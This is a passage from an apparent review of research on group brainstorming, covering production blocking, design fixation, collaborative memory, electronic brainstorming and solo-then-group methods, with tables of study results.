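| 4 | Board-game night | Waits | Reads about the basement, which activates the building |
| 5 | Failure | Says "film evenings" | Phone booths |
| 6 | Failure | Activates events again | A workshop in the storeroom |
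| 7 | New cue activates lending | Thinks of author talks | A roof garden |
| 8 | Tools | Waits | Failure |
| 9 | Sewing machines | Waits | Failure |
| 10 | Musical instruments | Says "author talks" | New cue activates lending |
| Result | 6 ideas, 2 categories | 2 ideas, 1 category | 5 ideas, 2 categories |

The waiting condition causes both kinds of harm found in the delay experiments. While Chloe repeats "film evenings" to herself, the rest of what she knows about events fades from her mind, so she has to activate it again at moment 6. Because her turn could come at any time, she returns to the easiest cluster instead of looking for a harder one.

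When Dan's idea arrives, Chloe changes category in one moment instead of the three she needed alone, two of which produced only failures. She also reaches the building, which she did not do alone. But the interruption makes her lose the board-game night. If Dan's idea had arrived at moment 5, just as she was running out of events, she would have had six ideas by moment 8. If he had suggested outdoor screenings, she would probably have stayed with events and found a few more.

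### The 2002 exposure experiment

In *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups* (2002), Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx tested how different kinds of incoming ideas affect people's own idea generation. Participants generated ideas while being exposed to others that the experimenters had prepared in advance. Some people received ideas from a wide range of categories, and others received many ideas from only a few categories. The experimenters also varied the order, either grouping ideas of the same kind together or mixing them randomly, and included a control condition.

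Compared with people in the control condition, people exposed to diverse ideas produced more diverse ideas, and people exposed to similar ideas produced more ideas per category. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, a dissertation that Stroebe and Nijstad helped to supervise, found that similar ideas led to as many ideas as diverse ones, but from fewer categories. As an invented example, one person might produce four ideas in each of ten categories, and another might produce eight in each of five. Both would have 40 ideas, so an experimenter who only counted ideas would see no difference.

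People's own ideas were as varied or as narrow as the ones they were given, so the same kind of exposure can either diversify or constrain their thinking. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of whole groups, because the experimenters chose the ideas people received and nobody had to wait for someone else to finish speaking.

People exposed to ideas in organised clusters produced better-organised ideas, as one would expect if each idea acts as a cue and a random sequence keeps changing the cue. Exposure also shortened the time people took to move between categories. According to the search model, moving to a new category is the hard step because people must activate new knowledge, and someone else's idea can help them do so.

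*Depth and originality.* The 2002 experiment measured how many ideas people had and which categories they fell into, but Rietzschel points out that it did not report how original the ideas were. He argues that staying within a few categories can lead people to original ideas. People usually offer the ideas that come to mind most easily, a tendency that the psychologist Thomas Ward called the path of least resistance. When asked for uses of a brick, most people start with building something, and few think of using it as a percussion instrument. Each category contains only a limited number of obvious ideas, so a person who keeps searching the same category should use these up and reach more unusual ones.

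Prepared ideas would have been an awkward way to test this, because they give the people who see them information that the others lack. Rietzschel wanted to direct people to a category without giving them any ideas, so before a session on ways to maintain or improve one's health, he asked participants open-ended questions about nutrition, hygiene or sport. In the control conditions, some people answered questions about politics, which tested whether answering questions of any kind warms people up, and others answered none. According to *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, research in this line found that exploring categories deeply led to more original ideas.

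Exposure to similar ideas may affect a group differently from an individual, which complicates any advice about it. A person who sees several examples about events may come up with more original ideas for events. If every member of a group sees those examples, each may be original in this way while the group's pool covers only a few categories. The group could have both originality and range if each member explores a different category in depth.

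### Do examples only use up the easy ideas?

Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, offer another explanation of narrowing that does not require any change in how people think. If Chloe would have thought of a café anyway, but an experimenter shows her one first, it no longer counts as her own idea and her list has one fewer category. Examples tend to be common ideas, so people who see them are likely to lose categories this way. Perttula and Liikkanen call this the sampling probability effect.

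They cite their own earlier experiment, in which half the participants received examples before they began and half received them twenty minutes into the session. Those who saw the examples first covered significantly fewer categories. Perttula and Liikkanen also doubt that examples widen people's thinking enough to matter. They concede that examples often trigger useful associations, but conclude from earlier design studies that this does not measurably increase the flexibility of a session's ideas as a whole.

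The sampling explanation is a good reason to distrust any count that leaves out the ideas people were given, but it fits the 2002 experiment poorly. If similar examples only used up the easy ideas in a few categories, people should have had fewer ideas left in those categories, but they produced more. Using up ideas also would not explain why people were quicker to change category. The disagreement about whether other people's ideas widen the search is harder to settle. Perttula and Liikkanen note that people in many of the design studies produced only three or four ideas, and someone who has barely started does not yet need help finding a new direction.

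### People have to take in what they hear

A remark can act as a cue only if the listener pays attention to it. If Chloe ignores Dan's suggestion about the basement, its links don't affect what she thinks of next, and her chance of thinking about the building stays at 10% or less. But listening takes time and effort that she could spend on her own ideas. The students who heard one another through earphones in 1987 gained nothing measurable from it, perhaps because they were also waiting to speak and had little chance to follow up what they heard.

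In *Cognitive and social comparison processes in brainstorming*, Dugosh and Paulus (2005) examined attention by exposing 160 people to either many or few ideas, which were either common or unique. They also varied the instructions to make some participants more likely to compare themselves with others. Participants generated more ideas of their own after seeing many ideas than after seeing few, and after seeing common ideas than after seeing unique ones. Those who remembered more of the ideas they had seen also tended to generate more.

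The link with memory fits the idea that attention matters, but it is only a correlation, and people with good memories may be better at producing ideas anyway. A long list of ideas supplies cues, but it may also raise output by setting a standard that people try to match, since the effect of seeing many ideas was greater among people whose instructions encouraged them to compare themselves with others. In an ordinary group both happen at once, so a rise in output does not by itself show that people's ideas are stimulating one another's thinking.

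Dugosh and Paulus's finding that common ideas prompt more ideas than rare ones is surprising. Connolly, Routhieaux and Schneider, in *On the effectiveness of group brainstorming*, had hypothesised that rare ideas would be especially stimulating. That would explain why large groups do well when they brainstorm by computer, since a large group is more likely to come up with something rare. The search model is consistent with Dugosh and Paulus's result. A common idea, such as a café, is probably linked to a great deal that the listener already knows, whereas a very odd one may not be linked to anything. But people who have more ideas after seeing common ones don't necessarily have more unusual ideas, and the common ones might lead mostly to familiar answers.

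### Simulated groups

Vincent Brown and Paul Paulus studied the problem by simulating groups on a computer. Their first model, presented in *A Simple Dynamic Model of Social Factors in Group Brainstorming* (1996), uses differential equations to track how fast each member produces ideas and how members affect one another's rates. A model of rates can describe people speeding up or slowing down together, but not why one remark leads to another.

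Their later simulations include the content of ideas by giving each member an associative memory, in which one idea makes some others more likely. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* reports that simulated groups have the potential to reach ideas that people brainstorming alone are less likely to generate. It recommends that people exchange ideas in writing or by computer, alternate between working alone and together, and form groups whose members differ from one another. These recommendations fit the search procedure, since writing removes the wait, time alone lets people follow up a cue, and someone with different knowledge is more likely to suggest a cluster that the others would have missed.

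"Potential" is an important qualification because a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, including how closely the simulated people attend to one another, and can't show how closely real people do. Newer simulations have the same limitation but specify the role of differences between people more exactly. In *The impact of social interaction and cognitive diversity on semantic search*, the researchers simulated pairs doing a word-association task and varied how much the partners' memories differed in structure. Pairs whose memories differed more searched more flexibly and produced more and rarer associations.

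Ahmed and Baten (2026), in *From semantic memory to collective creativity*, give each simulated person a network of 100 concepts. The network starts as a ring in which every concept is linked to its four nearest neighbours. The program then redirects some links at random, creating shortcuts to distant concepts. An idea session is a random walk along the links from a starting concept. Simulated people whose networks divide more sharply into clusters visit fewer different concepts (a correlation of −0.90 across 500 networks), because the walk tends to stay within one cluster.

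Ahmed and Baten simulated listening by adding the links from one person's walk to another person's network, then running a new walk for the second person from the same starting point. They measured the overlap between the two people's first walks as the number of concepts both had visited divided by the number that at least one had visited. For each increase of 0.10 in this overlap, the listener reached 0.58 fewer new concepts on the second walk. A partner whose first walk was similar had few new links to add. Some of the new concepts would have turned up without a partner, since a second random walk seldom repeats the first, so the figure is better evidence of how the benefit varies between partners than of how large it is.

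Ahmed and Baten also tested what happens when two people draw on the same source. They simulated pairs of listeners with sharply clustered networks and gave them either the walk of one wide-ranging person or the walks of two different ones. Listeners who shared a source had more similar ideas afterwards, even though they never interacted. Their overlap rose by 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahmed and Baten call this effect large because it was very consistent over 495,000 comparisons, but it is small in absolute terms and comes from a single exposure.

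In this simulation, every listener absorbs everything in the partner's walk. Ahmed and Baten leave partial uptake and selective attention for later work. Real people might gain less from an unusual partner than the simulation suggests if they ignore the remarks furthest from their own thinking. Likewise, two people who consult the same source might not become as similar as the simulation suggests if they notice different parts of it.

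## 1991 to 2011: how other people's ideas narrow thinking

In the 2002 exposure experiment, people who received ideas from only a few categories kept to few categories themselves. Psychologists had been studying this narrowing for a decade by then, but mostly in people who worked alone after seeing an example on paper. Steven Smith, a psychologist at Texas A&M University, co-wrote three of the main papers, on engineers copying a sample design (1991), students inventing toys and animals (1993), and groups exchanging ideas in a chat window (2011).

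Psychologists already knew that experience can make a puzzle harder to solve. In experiments by Luchins in the 1940s, people solved a series of problems about measuring water with jars, all of which could be solved with one method. When a later problem needed a different method, they typically tried the old one anyway. Design problems and brainstorming questions have many possible answers instead of the single right answer of a puzzle like this, so experience might affect which answers come to mind.

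### Engineers and the leaking cup

Jansson and Smith asked engineering students to design a car rack for bicycles, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. According to *Using precedents in a design task*, a thesis chapter from Delft University of Technology, every student read a written statement of the problem, and some also saw a picture of an existing solution. They had an hour to produce as many designs as they liked. The experimenters had listed the picture's characteristic features beforehand and counted how many appeared in the students' designs. In one class, 15 students worked without the picture and 16 with it, according to an outline of the paper on a Chinese mind-mapping site, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023).

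Students who had seen the picture reproduced its features significantly more often. Jansson and Smith had deliberately chosen problematic features, some of which contradicted the brief, according to Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* The sample measuring cup had no overflow device, for instance, and students who saw it tended to leave one out too, according to Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*. Students even copied features that the instructions had told them not to use. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation, a "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer comes up with. They found it again in a test of 13 professional engineers from one company.

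Perttula and Liikkanen suspect that some of this copying was deliberate. Engineers often break a complex problem into parts and solve one part at a time, so someone with a new idea for a cup's lid may choose to reuse the sample's handle. This could explain why people keep a sample's workable parts, but not why they keep a fault they have noticed.

Fixation also depends on the designer and the example. In 1996 Purcell and Gero repeated the experiment with mechanical engineers and industrial designers, and only the engineers copied from the example. Purcell and Gero attributed the difference to industrial designers' training, which encourages distinct solutions, and suggested that these designers may instead be fixated on being different. However, *Using precedents in a design task* notes that Purcell and Gero compared only technical principles and functional details. They would not have counted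 an industrial designer who borrowed an example's shape or style as copying. In another of their experiments, an example caused fixation only if it was familiar.

### Toys and creatures from another planet

A student who copies a bicycle rack may be unable to think of another rack that works. Smith and colleagues removed this difficulty by giving people tasks with no practical problem to solve. In their first experiment, 94 psychology students had 20 minutes to draw as many new toys as they could, and another 20 minutes to draw creatures for an imaginary planet like Earth. They could not draw real toys or animals. Before each task, about half the students looked at three example drawings for 90 seconds and then put them away.

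The three examples for each task shared three arbitrary features. Every example toy had a ball, involved a lot of physical activity and used electronics. Every example creature had four legs, antennae and a tail. The figures below are the average share of a student's own designs that had each feature.

| Feature | Students who saw no examples | Students who saw examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toy with a ball | 11% | 31% |
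| Toy with much physical activity | 23% | 39% |
| Toy with electronics | 30% | 35% |
| Creature with antennae | 5% | 17% |
| Creature with a tail | 15% | 37% |
| Creature with four legs | 14% | 19% |

Four of the six differences were statistically significant, but those for electronics and four legs were not. Students in both conditions drew about three designs per task, so the examples changed what students drew but not how many designs they produced.

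The second experiment, with 91 students, tested whether the effect lasted after a delay. Students in the examples condition saw both sets of examples at the start, so 23 minutes passed before they reached the second task. For creatures, the average across the three features was 42% right after the examples, compared with 19% for students who saw none. After the delay, it was 26%, compared with 10%. The gap shrank from 23 percentage points to 16, but the change was not significant.

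Students may also have copied the examples because they took them as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. Smith and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, with four conditions of 20 students each. Students who saw no examples averaged 16% across the three features, and students who saw examples without further instruction averaged 25%. Students who were told that the examples were among the best ideas so far, and that similar ones would be preferable, averaged 44%. If students had already taken the examples alone as a request for similar designs, this instruction should have made little difference. The remaining students read a warning that examples restrict creativity and a request to make their designs as different as possible. They averaged 33%, significantly higher than students who had seen no examples.

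Smith and colleagues concluded that the copying was unintentional. But the warning may simply have failed because it did not name the features that mattered. A student could invent a creature that looked nothing like the examples and still give it a tail. The simple comparison between 16% and 25% was also not statistically significant in this experiment, although the two earlier experiments had found the effect with more people.

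Later work suggests that people copy examples less under some conditions. Perttula and Liikkanen cite experiments by Landau and colleagues in which people copied less when something helped them keep track of where an idea came from, such as having the examples in view as they worked. In *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods* (2013), Howard, Maier and colleagues gave Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that had learned about fixation copied fewer elements.

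The 1993 experiments measured how closely people's creatures resembled the examples, but nobody rated how good or original the drawings were. A creature that shares a feature with the examples, such as a tail, can still be more inventive than one that doesn't. The resemblance matters more for a set of drawings. Everyone in the examples condition had seen the same three examples, so their creatures also became more like one another in these features.

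### Why part of a list hinders the rest

Smith and colleagues compared the effect of their examples to part-list cueing, a finding from memory research that Slamecka demonstrated in 1968. If two people memorise the same 30 words and one of them then sees 15 of the words as reminders, that person usually recalls fewer of the other 15 than the person who sees no reminders.

One explanation is that memories compete for retrieval. In the memory model that Nijstad and Stroebe adapted for brainstorming, strengthening one memory lowers the chance of retrieving the others. If four words each have a strength of 1, each has a 25% chance of being retrieved. If seeing one of them raises its strength to 5, the chance for each of the others falls to 12.5%, even though their own strength hasn't changed, and the person keeps coming back to the word they just saw.

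The other explanation is that reminders disrupt a person's own way of organising the list. Mannering, Rajaram and Jones (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Model of Collaborative Memory*, note that the effect depends on the reminders being a random selection, which would conflict with any order the person had built up.

Groups have a similar difficulty. In the usual experiment, people study a list alone and then recall it in either interactive or nominal groups. The interactive groups tend to recall less, a result called collaborative inhibition.

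Mannering and colleagues review three explanations for the loss. They find little evidence that people in the group try less hard. Waiting for others to speak may contribute but does not seem sufficient. The best-supported explanation is that members disrupt one another's recall. If Ana has arranged the words as a story and Ben has arranged them by first letter, each word Ben calls out pulls Ana away from her story. Gates, Suchow and Griffiths (2021) note in *Memory transmission in small groups and large networks* that the loss disappears when the group members are experts in the subject or have studied the list in a similar order. These groups still have to take turns, so waiting alone cannot be the cause.

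Mannering and colleagues also linked several copies of the memory model so that each word one copy generated became the next cue for all of them. The linked copies reproduced the group loss. Since the model has no motives or social anxieties, disruption alone could cause the loss, but the simulation does not establish that it does so in people.

The size of the loss is less certain. Gates and colleagues had people recall 60 words in online chatrooms of 2 to 16 people. Groups of three recalled about nine fewer words than the combined total of three people working alone, a moderate effect (d = 0.60). Groups of two, four and eight showed no significant loss, and groups of 16 lost about three words. These results did not match an earlier computer model, which had predicted that the loss would keep growing up to about 16 people. Some participants had taken part more than once, but a second experiment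 with only new participants did not find the predicted growth either.

### Is inventing like remembering?

Basden and colleagues (1997) ran four experiments and linked them to brainstorming, according to a summary on Memory Key, a website about memory. They proposed that a person looking for ideas forms a plan for searching memory. When someone else makes a suggestion, the person tends to drop that plan and adopt one that fits the suggestion better.

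The comparison is reasonable as far as retrieval goes, because even a wild idea has to be built from things a person knows. But a memorised list is finite, so if Ana never recalls the word "violin", her score is one word lower and nothing can replace it. If she never thinks of the library's basement during a brainstorm, she can still think of another evening event, and her total may not fall. In the 1993 experiments, examples likewise left the number of designs unchanged.

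Group members who have studied the same list also have little new to tell one another. But in a brainstorm, Ben may know something about building regulations that Ana doesn't, and his remark can give her material she could not have recalled alone.

The two kinds of interference should look different in a transcript, since someone whose search plan has been disrupted should jump between topics, whereas someone fixated on a suggestion should stay close to it. Part-list cueing is therefore a better guide to which ideas a brainstormer will miss than to how many they will have.

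### Kohn and Smith's chat groups

Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith (2011) tested whether group members fixate on one another's ideas the way designers fixate on a picture. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes their three experiments. In the first, undergraduates had 20 minutes at a computer to list ways to improve Texas A&M University. Half of them worked in groups of four and could read the other three members' ideas in a chat window. The rest worked alone, and Kohn and Smith pooled their ideas afterward to form nominal groups.

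The nominal groups had more ideas and covered more categories. According to a consultancy's summary, RapidBI's *Group think limits brainstorming benefits*, they had up to 44% more ideas, and the study had 160 participants. The chat groups went deeper into the categories they covered, particularly late in the session. Nobody in a chat has to wait for a turn, so ordinary production blocking cannot explain the gap, although reading takes time that people could spend typing. The design cannot separate the effect of what people read from the effect of being in a group.

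In the second experiment, Kohn and Smith controlled which ideas people read. Each participant chatted with one partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters. The partner sent between one and twenty typical ideas from the categories that had been most common in the first experiment, such as transportation and food. People who received many ideas covered fewer categories, their ideas were less novel, and they seldom explored uncommon categories that the partner had not mentioned. Their total number of ideas did not change significantly, so they produced more ideas per category.

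Like the 2002 experiment, this one fits poorly with Perttula and Liikkanen's sampling explanation, because people still had plenty to say on the partner's topics. A social explanation is more plausible. People may stay on a partner's subject out of politeness, or take the partner's twenty conventional suggestions as a sign of what the task requires. The 1993 instructions ruled out this kind of compliance only for drawings on paper. Kohn himself thinks people are often unaware of the influence, and says in Medical Xpress' *That was my idea* that fixation on others' ideas "can occur unconsciously".

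*Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* (Zhou, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test in China with 80 pairs of students, who used the messaging app WeChat to submit ideas for improving their university. The half of the pairs who could see each other's ideas covered 12.58 categories on average, against 14.13 for those who could not. This narrowing was modest, and fear of judgment had a larger effect. Pairs who expected other participants to evaluate their ideas covered 11.65 categories, against 15.05 for pairs who did not.

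When pairs did not expect to be judged, those who saw each other's ideas produced fewer ideas than those who did not (29.85 against 36.05). When they expected to be judged, both kinds of pair produced about 20. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a visible partner makes being judged less frightening, which would offset some of the harm.

Unlike Kohn and Smith, they found no loss of novelty, but their measure is a blunt one. For a category that contains $n$ of the $N$ ideas in the whole study, the novelty score is

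$$\frac{N/n}{N/100} = \frac{100}{n}$$

Every idea in a category with 50 entries scores 2, and every idea in a category with five entries scores 20. A brilliant suggestion about the cafeteria therefore gets the same score as a request for longer cafeteria hours. This measure cannot detect whether seeing others' ideas leads people to explore a popular category until they reach its more unusual ideas.

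### What a break does

In Kohn and Smith's third experiment, some participants received typical ideas, only in the first half of the session, and others received none. Some people in each group then spent five minutes on an unrelated task (solving mazes, according to RapidBI), while the rest had no break. Among those who had received ideas, people who took the break produced 86% more ideas in the second half and covered 57% more categories than people who didn't. The break made no difference to those who had received no ideas.

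These percentages apply only to the second half, when most people are running out of ideas. In an invented example, a rise from 7 ideas to 13 is a gain of 86%, and a rise from 7 categories to 11 is a gain of 57%. The percentage gain over the whole session would be smaller. The abstract of Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, however, describes the findings on breaks as mixed.

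If a break worked by resting people, it should also have helped those who had seen no ideas. The result fits Smith's earlier proposal that time away from a problem lets unhelpful ideas fade, so that people return with a fresh view. Zhou and colleagues also found that breaks reduced the harm from seeing a partner's ideas.

The 1993 experiments seem to point the other way, since people were still copying features after 23 minutes. But those students spent the delay on another drawing task before starting the one the examples were for, while Kohn and Smith's participants stopped in the middle of a search. The studies also measured different outcomes. Someone could come back from a break with many new topics and still borrow details from an example.

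If forgetting is what helps, groups may be at a disadvantage. They usually remember more than individuals do, so one member may remind the others of a misleading solution they had forgotten. *Individual and Group Performance on Insight Problems* raises this possibility in connection with an experiment in which individuals and groups of three tried the same picture puzzles twice.

### When examples help

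Designers often look for examples, which can help them as well as cause fixation. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas resembling them and covered fewer categories, as Jansson and Smith would have expected. But their ideas were also more novel, and the more closely people copied the examples, the better their solutions tended to be. The link between copying and quality makes sense if many of the examples were good solutions, unlike the deliberately flawed ones Jansson and Smith used in 1991.

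Examples improved novelty and quality most when they were few and uncommon. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example may lead people to search one remote area thoroughly instead of hopping between familiar ones. In Kohn and Smith's experiment, by contrast, a confederate sent up to twenty ideas from the most popular categories. The fall in novelty in that experiment is compatible with the rise in the meta-analysis because people narrowed their search in both cases, but the examples determined whether they searched ordinary or unusual areas.

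Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, also argue that only some examples are restrictive, which would explain why others stimulate creativity. Telling them apart is hard because examples differ in many ways at once. *On the Benefits and Pitfalls of Analogies for Innovative Design* separates three of these differences: how distant the example's field is from the problem, how common the example is, and whether it is a picture or text. In a 2016 review, *Inspiration and fixation*, Vasconcelos and Crilly counted 14 variables that researchers had manipulated across 25 similar experiments, and found that the results varied greatly. Most of this research, as Crilly and Cardoso point out, concerns the early stage of designing physical products, so it may not apply to a meeting about a library's programme.

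Even how common an idea is has no consistent effect on the ideas that follow. Dugosh and Paulus found that common ideas prompted more ideas than rare ones, while other experiments have found that rare input leads to more novel combinations. De Jonge, Rietzschel and Van Yperen (2018), in *Stimulated by Novelty?*, propose that the effect depends on who receives the ideas. In three experiments with about 80 students each, people brainstormed alone for ten minutes about healthy living but believed that a partner was online with them. Novel ideas from the supposed partner were more stimulating for people with little need for structure, meaning a preference for clarity and predictability, and for people with a strong need for autonomy. People who received ideas that did not suit their needs enjoyed the task less and felt more blocked than people who received none. Sharing the same unusual example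 with everyone in a meeting could therefore stimulate some members and hinder others.

In another 2011 study, Kohn, Paulus and Choi gave people ideas to combine into new ones, and groups did better at this than people working alone. The Psychologist reports that judges rated groups' combinations of rare ideas as more novel and more feasible than individuals' combinations. When the starting ideas were common, the groups' combinations scored higher on impact. Narrowing does less harm in such a task because participants already have ideas and need to find connections between them.

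## 1991 to 2022: group methods designed to reduce the losses

Groups lose ideas mainly because members have to wait their turn, and lose variety because members stay close to what they have just heard. People who work apart avoid both losses, but they miss remarks that could have prompted new ideas. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested methods that let people exchange ideas with less waiting or less narrowing. Each method removes some causes of loss and leaves others, so its results also help show why the losses occur.

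| Method | What it should remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic brainstorming: everyone types at once and can read the others' ideas | Waiting, and some fear of judgment if entries are anonymous | Fixation, free riding, time spent reading |
| Solo-then-group work: people think alone, then meet | Waiting and fixation on others' ideas, until the group meets | All the usual losses during the meeting |
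| Brainwriting: people write ideas on paper and pass them on | Waiting for a turn to speak | Fixation, and fear of judgment if neighbours know who wrote what |
| Debate: members may criticise one another's ideas | Reluctance to disagree | Waiting |
| Limited exposure: each person sees only some of the ideas | Some fixation, and the feeling that others have taken all the good ideas | Free riding |

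### Typing instead of talking

In electronic brainstorming, people type their ideas into linked computers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Brainstorming Electronically* describes a session in which ten employees of an insurance company looked for ways to cut costs. Whenever someone entered an idea, the program displayed a random selection of the group's ideas without names. The team had more than 85 ideas within 20 minutes. Sorting them and deleting duplicates took another hour and a half and left 49, so people had probably repeated one another often, even though they could see some of the group's ideas.

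Across five studies with more than 800 people, electronic groups produced 25% to 50% more ideas than groups that talked when there were four members, and nearly 200% more when there were twelve. *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size* (Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues, 1992) made this comparison in two experiments, with 120 and 144 students in groups of 2 to 12. But spoken groups fall further behind nominal groups as they grow, so any method that removes waiting for a turn to speak will look better against them at larger sizes. Nominal groups are a stricter standard because their members don't wait either.

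Group size affected how electronic groups compared with nominal ones. Dennis and Valacich (1993), in *Computer Brainstorms*, found that electronic groups of twelve produced more ideas than nominal groups of twelve, while electronic groups of six did no better than nominal groups of six. *Idea Generation in Computer-Based Groups* (Valacich, Dennis and Connolly, 1994) reported the same advantage for large groups in three experiments. In the two studies of *Group, Sub-Group, and Nominal Group Idea Generation*, a whole electronic group produced more and better ideas than the same number of people working individually or in several smaller groups.

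Valacich and his colleagues ran a fourth experiment to explain the gain, and attributed a significant part of it to the removal of blocking. That can explain why electronic groups match nominal groups, but not why large electronic groups outperform them, since nominal groups have no blocking either. Cognitive stimulation could explain the rest, because a larger group supplies more cues.

A simpler possibility is that people who can see the list avoid repeating it. Suppose there are 60 equally obvious ideas and each person working alone thinks of ten. A nominal group of four will have about 31 different ideas among its 40 entries. A nominal group of twelve will have only about 53 among its 120, so more than half of its entries will be duplicates. Members of an electronic group can skip an idea that is already on the screen and think of another, so large electronic groups could produce more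 different ideas than nominal groups of the same size even if nobody's idea stimulated anyone else's thinking.

Reading others' ideas can also narrow the search for new ones. Dennis, Valacich and colleagues (1997), in *The Effectiveness of Multiple Dialogues in Electronic Brainstorming*, observe that group members often pursue the same set of ideas, which they call cognitive inertia. They suggest that a group could hold several typed discussions at once, so that members could switch to another when one gets stuck on a theme.

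### Was the gain an illusion?

Pinsonneault and colleagues (1999), in *Electronic Brainstorming*, thought the evidence that electronic groups could beat nominal ones was weak. They compared nominal groups, spoken groups, and electronic groups with and without anonymity. They used both existing groups and groups formed for the experiment. The topics varied in social sensitivity, and anonymity should help most with sensitive ones. Overall, nominal groups significantly outperformed the other three. Even in the conditions that should have favoured electronic groups, nominal groups were at least as productive.

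Pinsonneault and his colleagues concluded that typing brings losses of its own, and that people overrate electronic sessions, as they do spoken ones, because taking part feels productive. Researchers could make the same mistake if they measure performance by asking participants how well the session went.

In *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, Dennis and Valacich conceded that small groups would do no worse, and possibly better, as nominal groups. They maintained that groups of nine or more people clearly gained from typing together. Pinsonneault and his colleagues replied, in *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity*, that neither theory nor data established this. The remaining disagreement was therefore about groups larger than most brainstorming meetings.

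Researchers from both sides later collaborated on *Patterns in Electronic Brainstorming* (Dennis, Pinsonneault and colleagues, 2008). They used three techniques that differed in how much people could benefit from others' ideas, and two group sizes to vary the temptation to free ride. They found no sign of free riding. Nominal groups produced more ideas than electronic groups in the first part of the session and fewer in the last part. They recommend giving electronic groups at least 30 minutes, since otherwise members are unlikely to benefit from one another's ideas.

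This pattern fits the search model of idea generation. At the start, people have plenty of ideas of their own, and reading only slows them down. Later their own cues stop working, and someone else's idea can help them start producing ideas again. The length of a session can therefore decide which method works better. The early experiments with spoken groups were short, so any late benefit from listening had little time to appear, although waiting to speak would still have held those groups back.

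Meta-analyses have not fully settled how electronic groups compare with nominal groups. Dennis and Williams (2008), in *Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming*, pooled 21 articles to study group size. They list two losses that remain when nobody has to take turns: most people type more slowly than they speak, and others' ideas can interrupt their thinking. A 2007 meta-analysis by DeRosa, Smith and Hantula found no difference between electronic and nominal groups. The same average would result if small electronic groups did worse than nominal groups and large ones did better.

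### Working alone first

Group members can avoid waiting to speak without using software if they think alone before they meet. Osborn recommended working alone, then in a group, then alone again, and researchers have since tried the same order with a language model as the partner. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) tested the first two steps with 44 students from a product design course, all trained in generating ideas.

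Groups of four had 30 minutes to think of products for students, either sports goods or things for a dorm room. In one condition, the group worked together the whole time. In the other, each person worked alone for 10 minutes and ranked their own ideas, and then the group spent 20 minutes sharing their ideas and developing new ones. Every student did both, with a different topic each time, and the order varied. After each session, the group had five more minutes to agree on its five best ideas.

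*Why the best idea depends on number, average and spread.* Girotra and colleagues judged each method by its best ideas, which are what matter for new products. They treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. Let $F(z)$ be the probability that a single idea scores $z$ or less. The best of $n$ ideas scores $z$ or less only if all of them do, which has probability $F(z)^n$ if the draws are independent. When scores cannot be negative, the expected score of the best idea, $M_n$, is

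$$E[M_n] = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - F(z)^n\right)\,dz$$

Because $F(z)$ is at most 1, a larger $n$ lowers $F(z)^n$ or leaves it unchanged, so the expected best score cannot fall. A higher average moves the whole distribution up, including its top end. A wider spread puts more ideas far above and far below the average.

Suppose ideas' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 12 ideas will then score about 6.6 on average, and the best of 28 about 7.0. If the 28 ideas are more alike in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.8, their best will average only about 6.6. A 20% smaller spread would therefore cancel the benefit of having more than twice as many ideas. Ideas that copy one another also aren't independent, so 28 variations on one theme give a group fewer chances at a high score than 28 independent ideas would.

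A group also has to recognise its best idea, which Girotra and colleagues treat as a separate factor. They expected solo-then-group work to do better on all four factors. To measure quality, they had 41 business students rate the ideas' business value and 88 college students rate how likely they were to buy each product, both on scales from 1 to 10.

| Result | Together throughout | Alone, then together |
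|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 11.82 | 28.45 |
| All ideas, business value | 4.52 | 4.79 |
| All ideas, likelihood of buying | 4.58 | 4.93 |
| Five best ideas, business value | 5.18 | 6.03 |
| Five best ideas, likelihood of buying | 5.30 | 6.20 |
| Five ideas the group chose, business value | 4.77 | 4.63 |
| Five ideas the group chose, likelihood of buying | 4.63 | 4.95 |

Solo-then-group work produced 2.4 times as many ideas, which Girotra and colleagues round up to "about three times", and the ideas were slightly better on average. The gap in quality was much larger among the five best ideas, partly because the best five of 28 ideas are a more select set than the best five of 12.

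But the groups lost most of this advantage when they chose among their ideas. The five ideas they picked scored about the same as their average idea, and on business value the difference between the two methods was no longer significant. A group's own ranking correlated with the outside ratings at below 0.2 for both methods, although the correlation was higher after solo work. Rankings people made alone, before the meeting, predicted the outside ratings better than the rankings of either type of group. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* mentions a related weakness, that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones.

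The results on spread are inconclusive because the two methods did not differ significantly on either scale. The measure is also imprecise because Girotra and colleagues used each individual rating's squared distance from the group's average, which mixes differences between ideas with disagreements between raters about the same idea.

Their experiment also has no condition in which people worked alone for the full 30 minutes, so it can show that ten minutes alone improves a meeting but not that the meeting adds anything to solo work. Changing from one phase to the next may also help by itself, since Mitchell (1998), in *The Effect of Break Task on Performance*, found that people who heard the brainstorming instructions again during a two-minute break later produced more ideas than people without a break.

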